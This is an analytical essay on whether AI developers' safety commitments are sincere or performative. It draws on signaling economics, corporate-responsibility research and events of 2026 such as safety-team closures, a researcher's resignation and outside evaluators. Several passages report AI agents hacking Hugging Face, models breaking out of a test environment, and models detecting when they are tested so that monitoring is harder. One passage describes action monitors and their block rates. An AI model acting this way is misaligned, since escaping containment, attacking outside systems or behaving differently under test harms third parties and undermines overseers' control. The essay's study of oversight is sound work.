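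### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false" and gives three reasons. The first is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning publicly about AI in 2023.

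The survey may overstate the concern if worried researchers were more likely to respond. Alexander also claims that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit to speak out. His resignation is hard to explain as an attempt to promote Google's products.

His second reason is that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote, so they are unlikely to have invented them as marketing. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate on safety, and he hired Hedley to work on the problem.

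The third reason is that these would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. Events in the autumn of 2026 give this some support, since the warnings preceded a delayed share sale for OpenAI and brought both companies the president's hostility. But companies do try foolish things, and McNamee's theory is that these two were panicking, so the stupidity of a plan is weaker evidence against it than a record from 2013.

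These reasons largely refute the claim that AI companies made up the danger to sell products. They are weaker against the capture charge, because a person can sincerely fear AI and also prefer regulation that hurts competitors. They also leave most of the distraction charge unanswered, since a true warning can draw attention away from other true warnings. They don't address the argument about power, because Anthropic still decides when it will stop, even if Amodei has worried about superintelligence since 2013.

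Sincere concern about AI's dangers can even make the companies' conduct look worse. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that anyone who believes the danger is real will naturally be appalled to see others who believe the same build AI at full speed.

### From motive to effect

Buterin's essay compares two plans for AI. One comes from a technology entrepreneur whose tone Buterin calls domineering and jingoistic. In the other, which Alexander has defended as a fallback, the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin considers the second plan thoughtful and well-meant, but says that functionally the two are "basically the exact same thing". In both, people who trust themselves accelerate so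 that people they don't trust won't get there first.

This claim is too strong if the careful companies use their lead for safety work, because the outcomes could differ a great deal. But a company under pressure could use its lead for its next product instead, and its earlier good intentions would not prevent that. Hedley's proposal shows how little sincerity can achieve. By Alexander's account, Amodei meant it seriously, but his side usually lost to Brockman's.

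A safety measure adopted for publicity can still work. Even if Anthropic had invited METR in only to impress investors, METR's staff would still have access and could find a problem and publish it. Advertising safety can also create obligations that a company never wanted, because opponents can hold it to its statements. Neely notes that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that what it said about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, deceived consumers. No court has yet tested the claims.

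Motive matters most when only the company can block a launch. The sincerity of its leaders may then be the public's only protection, so outsiders need some way to judge it, which they wouldn't need if a regulator could block the launch.

### What a commitment costs a company that doesn't mean it

Economists who study signaling look at what a statement costs the person who makes it. Let b be what a company gains when people believe it cares about safety. Let s be the cost of a commitment to a company that means it, and f the cost to a company that is faking. A commitment separates the two when

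s < b < f

because the sincere company then gains by making it and the faker loses. The total expense matters less than the difference between s and f. A donation to a university costs both companies the same. Giving an outside body the power to halt a launch costs little to a company that would have halted anyway, but could cost a faker the whole launch.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or faking. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of fakers would publish an essay about AI risk, reading one should raise the observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to only 51%. If 60% of sincere companies but 10% of fakers would accept an outside veto, seeing the company accept one should raise that estimate from 50% to 86%.

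By this test, Amodei's essay is weak evidence. The METR arrangement is better evidence because it could expose a company with something to hide, though the redactions reduce that risk because Anthropic decides what falls into the permitted categories. If the attorneys general win, safety claims will become more informative, because false claims will cost more while true ones will cost about the same as before. OpenAI's recent pause in training its most advanced models is also evidence, to the extent that the delay was expensive.

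Resignations are also signals, and they often cost more. Kokotajlo put $2 million at risk, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that quitting a laboratory while raising the alarm plainly works. The sacrifice is good evidence that the person believes the warning, but it is not evidence that the warning is correct, just as a company can spend heavily on a safeguard that fails.

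When Sacks challenges companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return, he is in effect demanding a costly signal. It would be hard to call a company that did this a fraud, but one that refuses may still be sincere because, as Adler argues, less careful competitors may overtake it if it slows down alone. In the terms above, s has then risen above b, and even sincere companies will not send the signal. In the numerical example, 40% of sincere companies would refuse an outside veto, so a refusal should lower the observer's estimate of the probability that a company is sincere to about 31%.

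A rule that binds every competitor would remove that excuse, and Adler favors agreements of this kind, with safeguards that each side can verify. The capture charge is also easiest to test on such rules, because a draft law shows which companies would bear the costs. A company seeking an advantage would push for requirements that its rivals can't afford, while a company that fears its own models should accept requirements that fall hardest on the largest developers, including itself.

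## The defense of imperfect and visible safety work

Rae and Provan supplied much of the vocabulary that critics of safety work use, yet they think organizations may need safety work even when it prevents no injuries. It helps people make sense of safety in an uncertain world. Without it, an organization could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its main business. Other defenders argue that an empty commitment can become a real one, and that much of what looks like deceit is confusion.

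### Why organizations need something to show

Regulators and customers rarely see the work itself. In Provan and Rae's 2020 talk to inspectors, Rae described roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even people from the company have to phone the supervisor to find out where a crew is, and the crew may work differently once the visitor arrives. An inspector who can't watch the work will ask for a document instead. Outsiders can't watch an AI developer train or test a model either. If the developer published nothing, they would have to trust it blindly or refuse to deal with it.

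The demand for proof also tends to persist after attempts to reduce it. Rae told the inspectors that when regulators step back, private audit and standards bodies expand, and he expected them to do a worse job than the regulators.

Provan went further and described safety as "a point of consensus amongst stakeholders". On this view, communities, regulators, companies and technical experts have to agree that a risk is acceptable, and visible safety work gives them something to discuss. This is persuasive about how much risk to accept, but agreement doesn't stop a trench from collapsing. Provan made the same point in the talk, where he refused to treat harnesses at five meters or shoring in deep excavations as optional.

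Rae's example of making sense of risk is the safety moment at the start of a meeting. He pointed out that managers spend the rest of the meeting on decisions that trade safety against other goals, while the safety moment gives them five minutes in which safety comes first. That benefit may justify five minutes, but not a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds. The argument also explains why safety theater survives, since a company can satisfy its audience with work that prevents no harm.

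### How an empty commitment can become real

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a case study of a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency adopted a new budgeting procedure on paper, but officials who disliked the ideas behind it kept setting budgets as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired specialists who could work with the procedure. These specialists believed in it, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to follow the procedure in practice.

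This is one agency, and the change depended on the newcomers staying long enough to gain influence. An AI company that hires safety researchers for the sake of its reputation might likewise find that they insist on doing safety work. But the change can presumably be reversed when such people leave, as Jan Leike left OpenAI.

Public promises may help the people who stay. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, examines corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's social and environmental commitments beyond what the law requires. It argues that a gap between words and action is not necessarily bad, because a stated aspiration can stimulate improvement even when the company doesn't fully live up to it. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one called public statements a "commitment device", according to a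 summary by Emerald Publishing. This is modest evidence, because people in such jobs have reason to think their statements matter.

OpenAI's promise of computing power to Leike's team shows both the value and the limits of such statements. It made his complaint about a shortage more than an ordinary grievance over resources, but by his account it did not prevent the shortage.

Talk can also make matters worse. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, argues that when managers use aspirational talk to persuade themselves, employees start to scrutinize it. If the managers carry on regardless, tension builds and people disengage. Talk leads to improvement only if managers let others challenge it. A promise to give safety work a fixed share of computing power is easier to challenge than a pledge to "take safety seriously", because it is clearer when the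 company has broken it.

### Faking it or muddling through

In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen asked why companies under the same outside pressure respond differently. They studied 17 multinationals in seven industries, matching companies of similar size within each industry. They conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions, and checked the answers against documents and independent ratings.

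All 17 companies had an ethics code, a mission statement that mentioned benefits to society, and reports on their social and environmental record. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members monitor their own compliance. The researchers judged that seven companies carried out their policies consistently, five in part and five poorly. The one company outside the Global Compact was among the seven that were consistent.

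Three companies, in food, energy and mining, appeared to be faking corporate social responsibility (CSR). Outsiders could not easily see what the companies did, and their managers valued CSR mainly as a way to reduce risks to the company. The managers also disagreed about what the company owed society. All three companies had put their CSR staff in communications or corporate relations. An executive at the energy company summed up its approach as "I do things well and I tell them even better."

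Another three companies, two in technology and one in chemicals, were muddling through. Their managers also disagreed, and outsiders wanted different things from the companies. Headquarters set a policy, then left regions or business units to interpret it. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China said that even headquarters didn't know enough about conditions there. Outsiders in these industries could find out a good deal about a company's practices, so deception would have been a poor strategy.

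The result depended on more than circumstances. In banking and food, companies could easily hide their practices, and outsiders disagreed about what they wanted. AI developers are in roughly the same position. Of the four companies studied in those industries, two carried out their policies fully, one did so in part and one did so poorly. One of the two successful companies saw business opportunities in winning outsiders' trust, and at the other, managers agreed about the company's responsibilities.

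The patterns are suggestive, but each rests on two or three companies. Crilly and colleagues studied only 17 companies and looked for combinations of four conditions, which allows 16 combinations. By their own measure, the two routes to failure account for 58% of it, and they say that establishing causes would take experiments or data collected over time. Agreement among managers also doesn't guarantee action, since managers at one mining company agreed on a narrow view of their responsibilities and spent little.

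A policy can also take time to show results. One bank adopted its policy only in 2004 and had a mediocre record when the researchers visited, but later ratings suggested improvement. Someone judging the bank at the time of that visit might have called the policy performative.

Whether a company is faking or muddling affects the remedy. Inspection can expose a company that is hiding something, but it won't help a middle manager who doesn't know what the policy requires. Deng and colleagues describe companies that required fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Those companies may have needed training more than exposure. Crilly and colleagues also warn that aggressive campaigning may lead executives to think mainly about risk, so that they comply with the letter of the law and spend on politics instead of real change.

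But confusion is a weak excuse, because it does the same harm as deceit and people who don't want to act can use it to justify doing nothing. For example, a regional head at one of the technology companies withdrew from a project with an education ministry, citing a lack of local acceptance. Leaders who know about the confusion and don't address it are also choosing to let it continue.

### False assurance and moral licensing

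An ineffective safety ritual wastes money, and if people trust it, it can also leave them in more danger than before. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) assessed 13 corporate social responsibility initiatives at four multinationals. In three of them, managers thought the initiative had achieved its aim, but evidence from the people it was meant to help suggested it had not. One of the three was a mining company's whistle-blowing program for safety issues. Managers who believe that workers will report every danger may stop looking for dangers themselves.

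A useful test can increase risk if it leads a company to drop a more effective check. Suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw. The company normally releases a model to a small group first, which catches 60% of such flaws and leaves a 4% chance that one reaches the public. The company then adds a test that catches 30% of them. If it keeps the small release and the two checks work independently, the chance falls to 2.8%. If managers trust the test so much that they skip the small release, the chance rises to 7%.

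Demonstrating safety can also take people's time away from providing it. In Provan and Rae's talk, Rae gave the example of industrial manslaughter laws. When a government introduces one, he said, a company's safety team stops managing safety and starts making sure the company has the right documents.

Moral licensing is a different problem, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterward. False assurance leads a manager to think the danger has gone, and better information would correct the mistake. But a manager who feels licensed may know about the danger and still think last month's safety pledge has earned the company some slack.

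The evidence for licensing comes mostly from psychology experiments on individuals. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of .31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, so the true effect may be smaller still. It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to a company, where the people who make a pledge may not be the ones who make the later decision. Defenders of aspirational talk expect a public pledge to make later good behavior more likely, which is the opposite of licensing. Both could happen, but a pledge that outsiders can check seems less likely to serve as a license.

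### Why some rituals last

A company can make a serious effort and still fail. Athanasopoulou and colleagues cite Nestlé, which set up monitoring and local training to fight child labor in its supply chain. Many years later the system had not substantially reduced child labor on cocoa farms.

Such means–ends gaps can persist because the activity serves other purposes, such as satisfying an auditor or protecting managers from blame, whether or not it prevents harm. The way companies divide up work can also hide the failure. Athanasopoulou and colleagues cite Stål and Corvellec's finding that separating responsibilities between units makes managers less aware of a gap, and that separating actions from results in time makes the gap seem legitimate. Rae told the inspectors that some design industries have one team to manage compliance and another to manage safety. This arrangement openly separates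 the two, but it may leave the compliance team with little reason to ask whether its work prevents harm.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues studied how companies narrow these gaps, using 81 interviews with managers and advisers and 70 documents. Two of the four companies, a mining company and a water utility, mostly achieved their goals, succeeding in five of the seven initiatives assessed there. Their local managers learned about local conditions and adapted the program to them. The mining company's HIV program, for instance, consulted the community and closely monitored how many employees took up treatment. Within three years, about 86% of the company's HIV-positive employees had registered, though the researchers altered some figures by up to 10% to conceal the companies' identities.

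The other two, a second mining company and a tobacco company, focused on applying the same practices everywhere and mostly failed. Their managers also saw CSR differently. Of the 36 people interviewed there, 17 said without being asked that it reduces risk, and none said that it raises profits. At the two more successful companies, 4 of 45 mentioned risk and 12 mentioned profits. This fits the finding by Crilly and colleagues that companies whose managers think mainly about risk are more likely to fake.

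Four companies is a small sample, and a tobacco company may fail to do good for reasons that local adaptation would not fix. The researchers also judged success by what managers and beneficiaries said instead of measuring outcomes independently, and some of the beneficiaries' views came from the managers.

Crilly and colleagues found that central coordination helped, while Athanasopoulou and colleagues favor local experiments, but the two studies measured different things. Crilly and colleagues asked whether a company carried out its policy consistently, so a company that applied a useless rule everywhere could score well. Athanasopoulou and colleagues asked whether the policy achieved its purpose. An AI company may need both a firm central rule that a dangerous result delays a launch and freedom for testers to change how they look for danger.

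### What an observer could check

The research suggests that a ritual is more likely to become practice under several conditions. Most of the evidence concerns social responsibility, so applying it to AI companies involves some guesswork.

| Condition | Main evidence | What to check at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| People who believe in the rule have influence | Tilcsik | Whether safety staff answer to those who approve launches or to the communications department, and how many have left |
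| Managers agree on something demanding | Crilly and colleagues | Whether managers, in separate interviews, name the same test result as a reason to delay a launch |
| Leaders see a benefit beyond avoiding blame | Crilly and colleagues; Athanasopoulou and colleagues | Whether managers' pay and budgets depend on safety results |
| Outsiders can see the practice | Crilly and colleagues | Whether evaluators can question staff and examine raw results |
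| Staff change what doesn't work | Athanasopoulou and colleagues | Dated records of tests that staff dropped or redesigned, with their reasons |

The last condition is the hardest to check. Athanasopoulou and colleagues note that outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate than consistency. A company that changes its tests before every launch may be learning from its mistakes, or it may be discarding tests that its models fail. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart more easily if the company recorded its reason for each change before it saw the new results, and ran the old test alongside the new one at least once.

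## How the criticism changes what organizations spend on safety

When critics persuade a company that some of its safety work is for show, the company may do less of that work or spend more on safety. The criticism can affect investment in safety in four ways. A manager may cut the practice. The company may move money from documents to technical controls. Executives may make a commitment binding, or let outsiders check whether the company keeps it. And the people who do the work may lose faith in it and leave, which reduces what the company can do even if the budget stays the same.

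Critics have to persuade different people in each case, and budgets also change for reasons unrelated to criticism. A company that closes a safety team during mass layoffs might have closed it without the criticism. The best evidence that the criticism mattered would be a dated memo in which the decision-maker gave it as the reason. Companies rarely publish such memos, so most of the cases below rely on timing and what people said afterward.

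### Cutting a practice that nobody has tested

Suppose a practice costs $2 million a year and averts $10 million of harm a year if it works. If p is the probability that it works, keeping it for a year brings an average net benefit of

p × $10 million − $2 million

which is positive when p is above 20%. A manager who puts p at 50% expects to gain $3 million a year. If critics lower that estimate to 15%, the expected gain becomes a loss of $500,000, and the manager cuts the practice. Nobody has measured anything, and the practice works as well or as badly as it did before.

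Complaints alone should seldom change a manager's mind much, because staff also complain about useful practices. Suppose a manager has a 90% chance of hearing a complaint about a useless practice and a 60% chance of hearing one about a practice that works. If the manager initially thinks a practice is 50% likely to work, one complaint should lower that estimate to 40%. It would take four independent complaints to bring it below 20%, and complaints from four people in one office who share a joke about the same form aren't independent.

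A manager who now sees a 15% chance that the practice works could also pay for a trial. A conclusive trial would have a 15% chance of showing that the practice works, and the company would then keep it and gain $8 million. Otherwise the company would drop it, as it would have done without the trial. The trial is therefore worth up to 15% of $8 million, or $1.2 million, and more if the practice would run for several years. Its value peaks at $1.6 million when the estimate is 20%, where keeping and dropping the practice look equally good. Even a manager who still puts the chance at 50% should pay up to $1 million for a trial, because there is an even chance that the company is wasting $2 million a year.

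Real trials are sometimes wrong. If a working practice passes the trial 80% of the time and a useless one passes 10% of the time, the trial's value to the manager who sees a 15% chance that the practice works falls to $790,000. If those rates are 50% and 30%, it falls to $90,000. A trial of a measure against rare disasters is likely to be closer to the second case, so a manager may reasonably decline to run it and still have no good grounds for the cut.

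The company's share of the harm also matters. If it would bear only half of the $10 million, the practice needs a 40% chance of working to pay for itself. Critics can then make the practice look unprofitable to the company by lowering the manager's estimate only from 50% to 35%, even though at 35% it is still worth a net $1.5 million a year to everyone combined.

Critics who want safety spending cut need to persuade only the person who controls the budget, though that person may fear blame if an accident follows. An auditor could check whether the criticism caused a cut by comparing the criticized practice with an equally expensive one that nobody had complained about. If the company dropped only the criticized practice, cost is a poor explanation. If it cut everything by 10%, the critics probably made little difference.

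### Safety and ethics teams that companies closed or merged

Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and that a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven. After that reorganization, a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules, and said it had added people who do such work in its product teams.

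Cost and competition explain Microsoft's closure of this team fairly well. Still, anyone who thinks safety work is mostly paperwork would not have expected it. Former members said their job was to show product teams how to apply the principles that the Office of Responsible AI wrote. If they were right, Microsoft kept the people who wrote the rules and dismissed people who helped engineers follow them.

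Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. According to The Information, a technology news site, most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and the change would help it expand this work. The staff stayed at the company, so the effect on safety investment depends on how they spent their time in their new groups. Meta has not made that information public.

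In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that Jan Leike had helped lead and said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its research. The company had promised the team 20% of its mid-2023 computing power over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to that amount and that OpenAI turned down its requests for more.

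The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Spread evenly, it came to 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power had tripled every year, it would have been nine times as large by mid-2025, and OpenAI could have kept its promise in full with an annual allotment equal to about 0.6% of the total.

OpenAI reorganized again in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

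In their public explanations, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI did not call their teams' work theater. This is weak evidence about what executives believed, because a company that had reached that conclusion would be unlikely to announce it. The explanation closest to that criticism is integration. A safety researcher who works alongside the engineers can influence a model while they are building it, whereas a separate team may only comment on the finished product. But a researcher who reports to the head of a product may also find it harder to object to the launch. To judge whether a merger was an improvement, an outsider could ask how much time former team members spent on safety a year later, and whether any of them had the authority to delay a release.

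### Moving money from documents to controls

Shah and other critics of paperwork want companies to put less effort into writing policies and more into software that enforces them. They have to persuade both the manager who assigns engineers and the regulator, client or auditor who asks for the documents. If only the manager agrees, the company pays for the documents as well as the software. Evidence that the argument had worked would be a fall in hours spent on documents as spending on controls rose.

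The largest recent shift toward safety controls followed accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic announced around the same time that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The Hugging Face break-in is a simpler explanation for this spending than the criticism that safety work is performative.

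凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, describes two similar controls. One monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers read the 50 or so with the highest priority. These controls run mostly on computing power and need few staff, so a headcount would miss most of the investment. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm.

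Anthropic doesn't seem to have cut back on documentation to fund its controls. Amodei noted in September that the company's model cards (also called system cards) and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he had quit. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and keeps making itself more capable. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his seven posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

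Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Coxon's charge that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. His criticism gives managers a reason to spend more on safety or slow down, rather than to cut a practice as they might if it were called theater.

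He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process." He thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. He also said models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

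Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and worked on pretraining, not safety reviews, so his seeing no compromises is limited evidence that there were none. Reporting that he saw none does make him more believable, since he could have made a more damaging accusation and didn't. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

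Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said the company still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concludes from this that the two men disagreed about whether someone who accepts the facts should keep building, not about the facts themselves.

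On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company admit outside evaluators with employee-like access. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models during training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators permanently, without waiting for anyone else.

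Coxon's resignation may not explain the commitment, even though the essay came out four days later. Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. His plan also had a precedent in "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement that more than 1,100 people, including Amodei, had signed by late July. Nearly half of the signatories were from Anthropic.

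Talks on an industry standards body also predate the resignation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test advanced models before release. A July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prompted the talks. The attention Coxon drew may still have made it harder for the companies to drop them.

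The resignation may have brought Amodei's announcement forward, or made a weaker one impossible to defend. Dated drafts of the essay and Anthropic's early correspondence with evaluators would help settle this. If a draft from August already contained the commitment, Coxon affected at most its timing.

### Opening the work to outsiders

A chief executive who accepts the criticism can let evaluators in without anyone else's agreement. Making a commitment binding requires others to act, such as a board that gives up some control, a legislature or the company's rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

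Amodei's essay contains the clearest sign that an argument about performative safety work influenced a decision. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Critics of safety publicity had been making that complaint for some time, and Amodei used it as a reason to give evaluators access.

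Amodei also had competitive reasons to admit evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. Competition can therefore increase safety investment as well as reduce it, and a company that hopes to attract researchers and investors has a reason to admit evaluators whether or not it accepts the critics' argument. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps the evaluators if they publish something damaging.

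OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, among other things. By then OpenAI had backed a bipartisan House bill that would require outside evaluators at leading AI companies, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, had encouraged similar steps. The argument may have persuaded OpenAI, but the company could also have been copying a rival or preparing for a law.

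Outside testing can also become performative. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior without other tools, including a duty for the company to fix the problems they find. Otherwise, she warned, their evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise."

Slowing down costs a company more than admitting evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public. He concluded that the company would accept evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is useful evidence here because a company can be sued for misleading investors.

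A month later Anthropic went somewhat further. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company decided to delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, to give engineers time to develop better safeguards. OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. In August Anthropic had seen no need to pause. Over the autumn Coxon, the incidents, the government and its own safety staff all added to the pressure for more caution, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed to the change.

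### When staff lose faith in the work

Safety staff can give up on safety work while their employer still wants to fund it. To test whether the criticism caused departures, a company could compare turnover on its safety teams with turnover among its other engineers of equal seniority. If both groups leave at the same rate, better offers from competitors are a likelier cause. Exit interviews would also help if people felt free to be honest.

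Interview studies show what wears these workers down. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to express their results in the metrics technology companies use to reward people, and that they took a personal risk when they raised concerns. Frequent reorganizations also cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Closing or merging a team can therefore hurt the work even when everyone keeps a job, because the staff have to find out again who will listen to them.

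In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and others in the industry about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Many lacked the power to resolve a concern, even in fairly senior jobs. Worries about income or immigration status held some back, and company incentives hindered others. More training in spotting problems would do little for engineers who lack the power to fix them.

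These studies support a plausible account of how cynicism spreads. Someone who raises a concern several times without result may stop raising it, or may settle for tasks that produce a number for the quarterly review. But neither study measured whether cynical staff found fewer problems than hopeful ones. The causation could also run the other way, since people on a team that achieves little have good reason to be cynical.

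People who lose confidence don't always leave. Hubinger thinks Anthropic has no adequate plan and still works there, while Coxon agreed with him about the danger and quit. If the most alarmed people tend to leave, their colleagues will face less argument at the next launch meeting. A quiet departure may also save the company a salary. Coxon's departure was unusual because so many people heard about it, and it may have helped increase safety investment at the company he left.

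### What companies disclose about safety investment

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. Research led by AI took about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research.

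| Published figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% for safety at Anthropic | Share of research and development computing in one week of July 2026 | Earlier and later weeks; safety's share of all the company's computing |
| About 20% for monitoring at OpenAI | Extra computing power that new safety monitoring requires | The total amount, and what OpenAI spends on other safety work |
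| More than 100 engineers at Anthropic | Additional staff it plans to move to safety | The size of the safety team before and after |
| At least six weeks at Anthropic | Delay before pretraining its next leading model | What the delay costs, and what the engineers achieve in that time |

The two percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic's is a share of research computing and OpenAI's is the extra computing that monitoring adds to a job. If a training job that needed 100 units of computing power now needs 120, monitoring uses a sixth of the new total, or about 17%. OpenAI's figure also covers only one safeguard on one kind of work.

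Computing power is also a poor guide to effort. Anthropic cautioned that the 6% doesn't represent its total investment, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts may use very little computing power. Dollar figures and staff numbers would help, but no leading developer appears to publish complete totals for either. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a figure.

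Money doesn't seem to be the constraint at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with about $800 billion in commitments for computing power. Skilled people, computing power and time are probably harder to spare.

Delay could easily be the largest cost. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If postponing the model cost the company 5% of six weeks' revenue, it would lose about $390 million. Moving 100 engineers to safety would cost $100 million a year if each cost the company $1 million. The 5% and $1 million figures are invented, but they show why counting safety staff could miss most of what a company gives up.

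Companies also decide for themselves what counts as safety, and criticism gives them a reason to include work that also improves their products, such as fine-tuning. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing jobs, label them by purpose and publish the totals. In the paper's made-up example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%.

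Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme, but argue that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points, that error would be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported. Such audits could catch a company that secretly continued a large research program, but might not detect one that halved its safety research.

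Other public sources only partly fill these gaps. The AI Safety Index grades companies on their practices, and press reports have described shorter testing periods at OpenAI, but neither regularly reports safety spending. Anthropic's 6% figure covers a week before Coxon resigned and before the company announced the transfer of more than 100 engineers. A second figure, calculated the same way for a week in 2027, would be the first public evidence of whether the share has grown.

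## Whether evaluations and red-teaming measure safety

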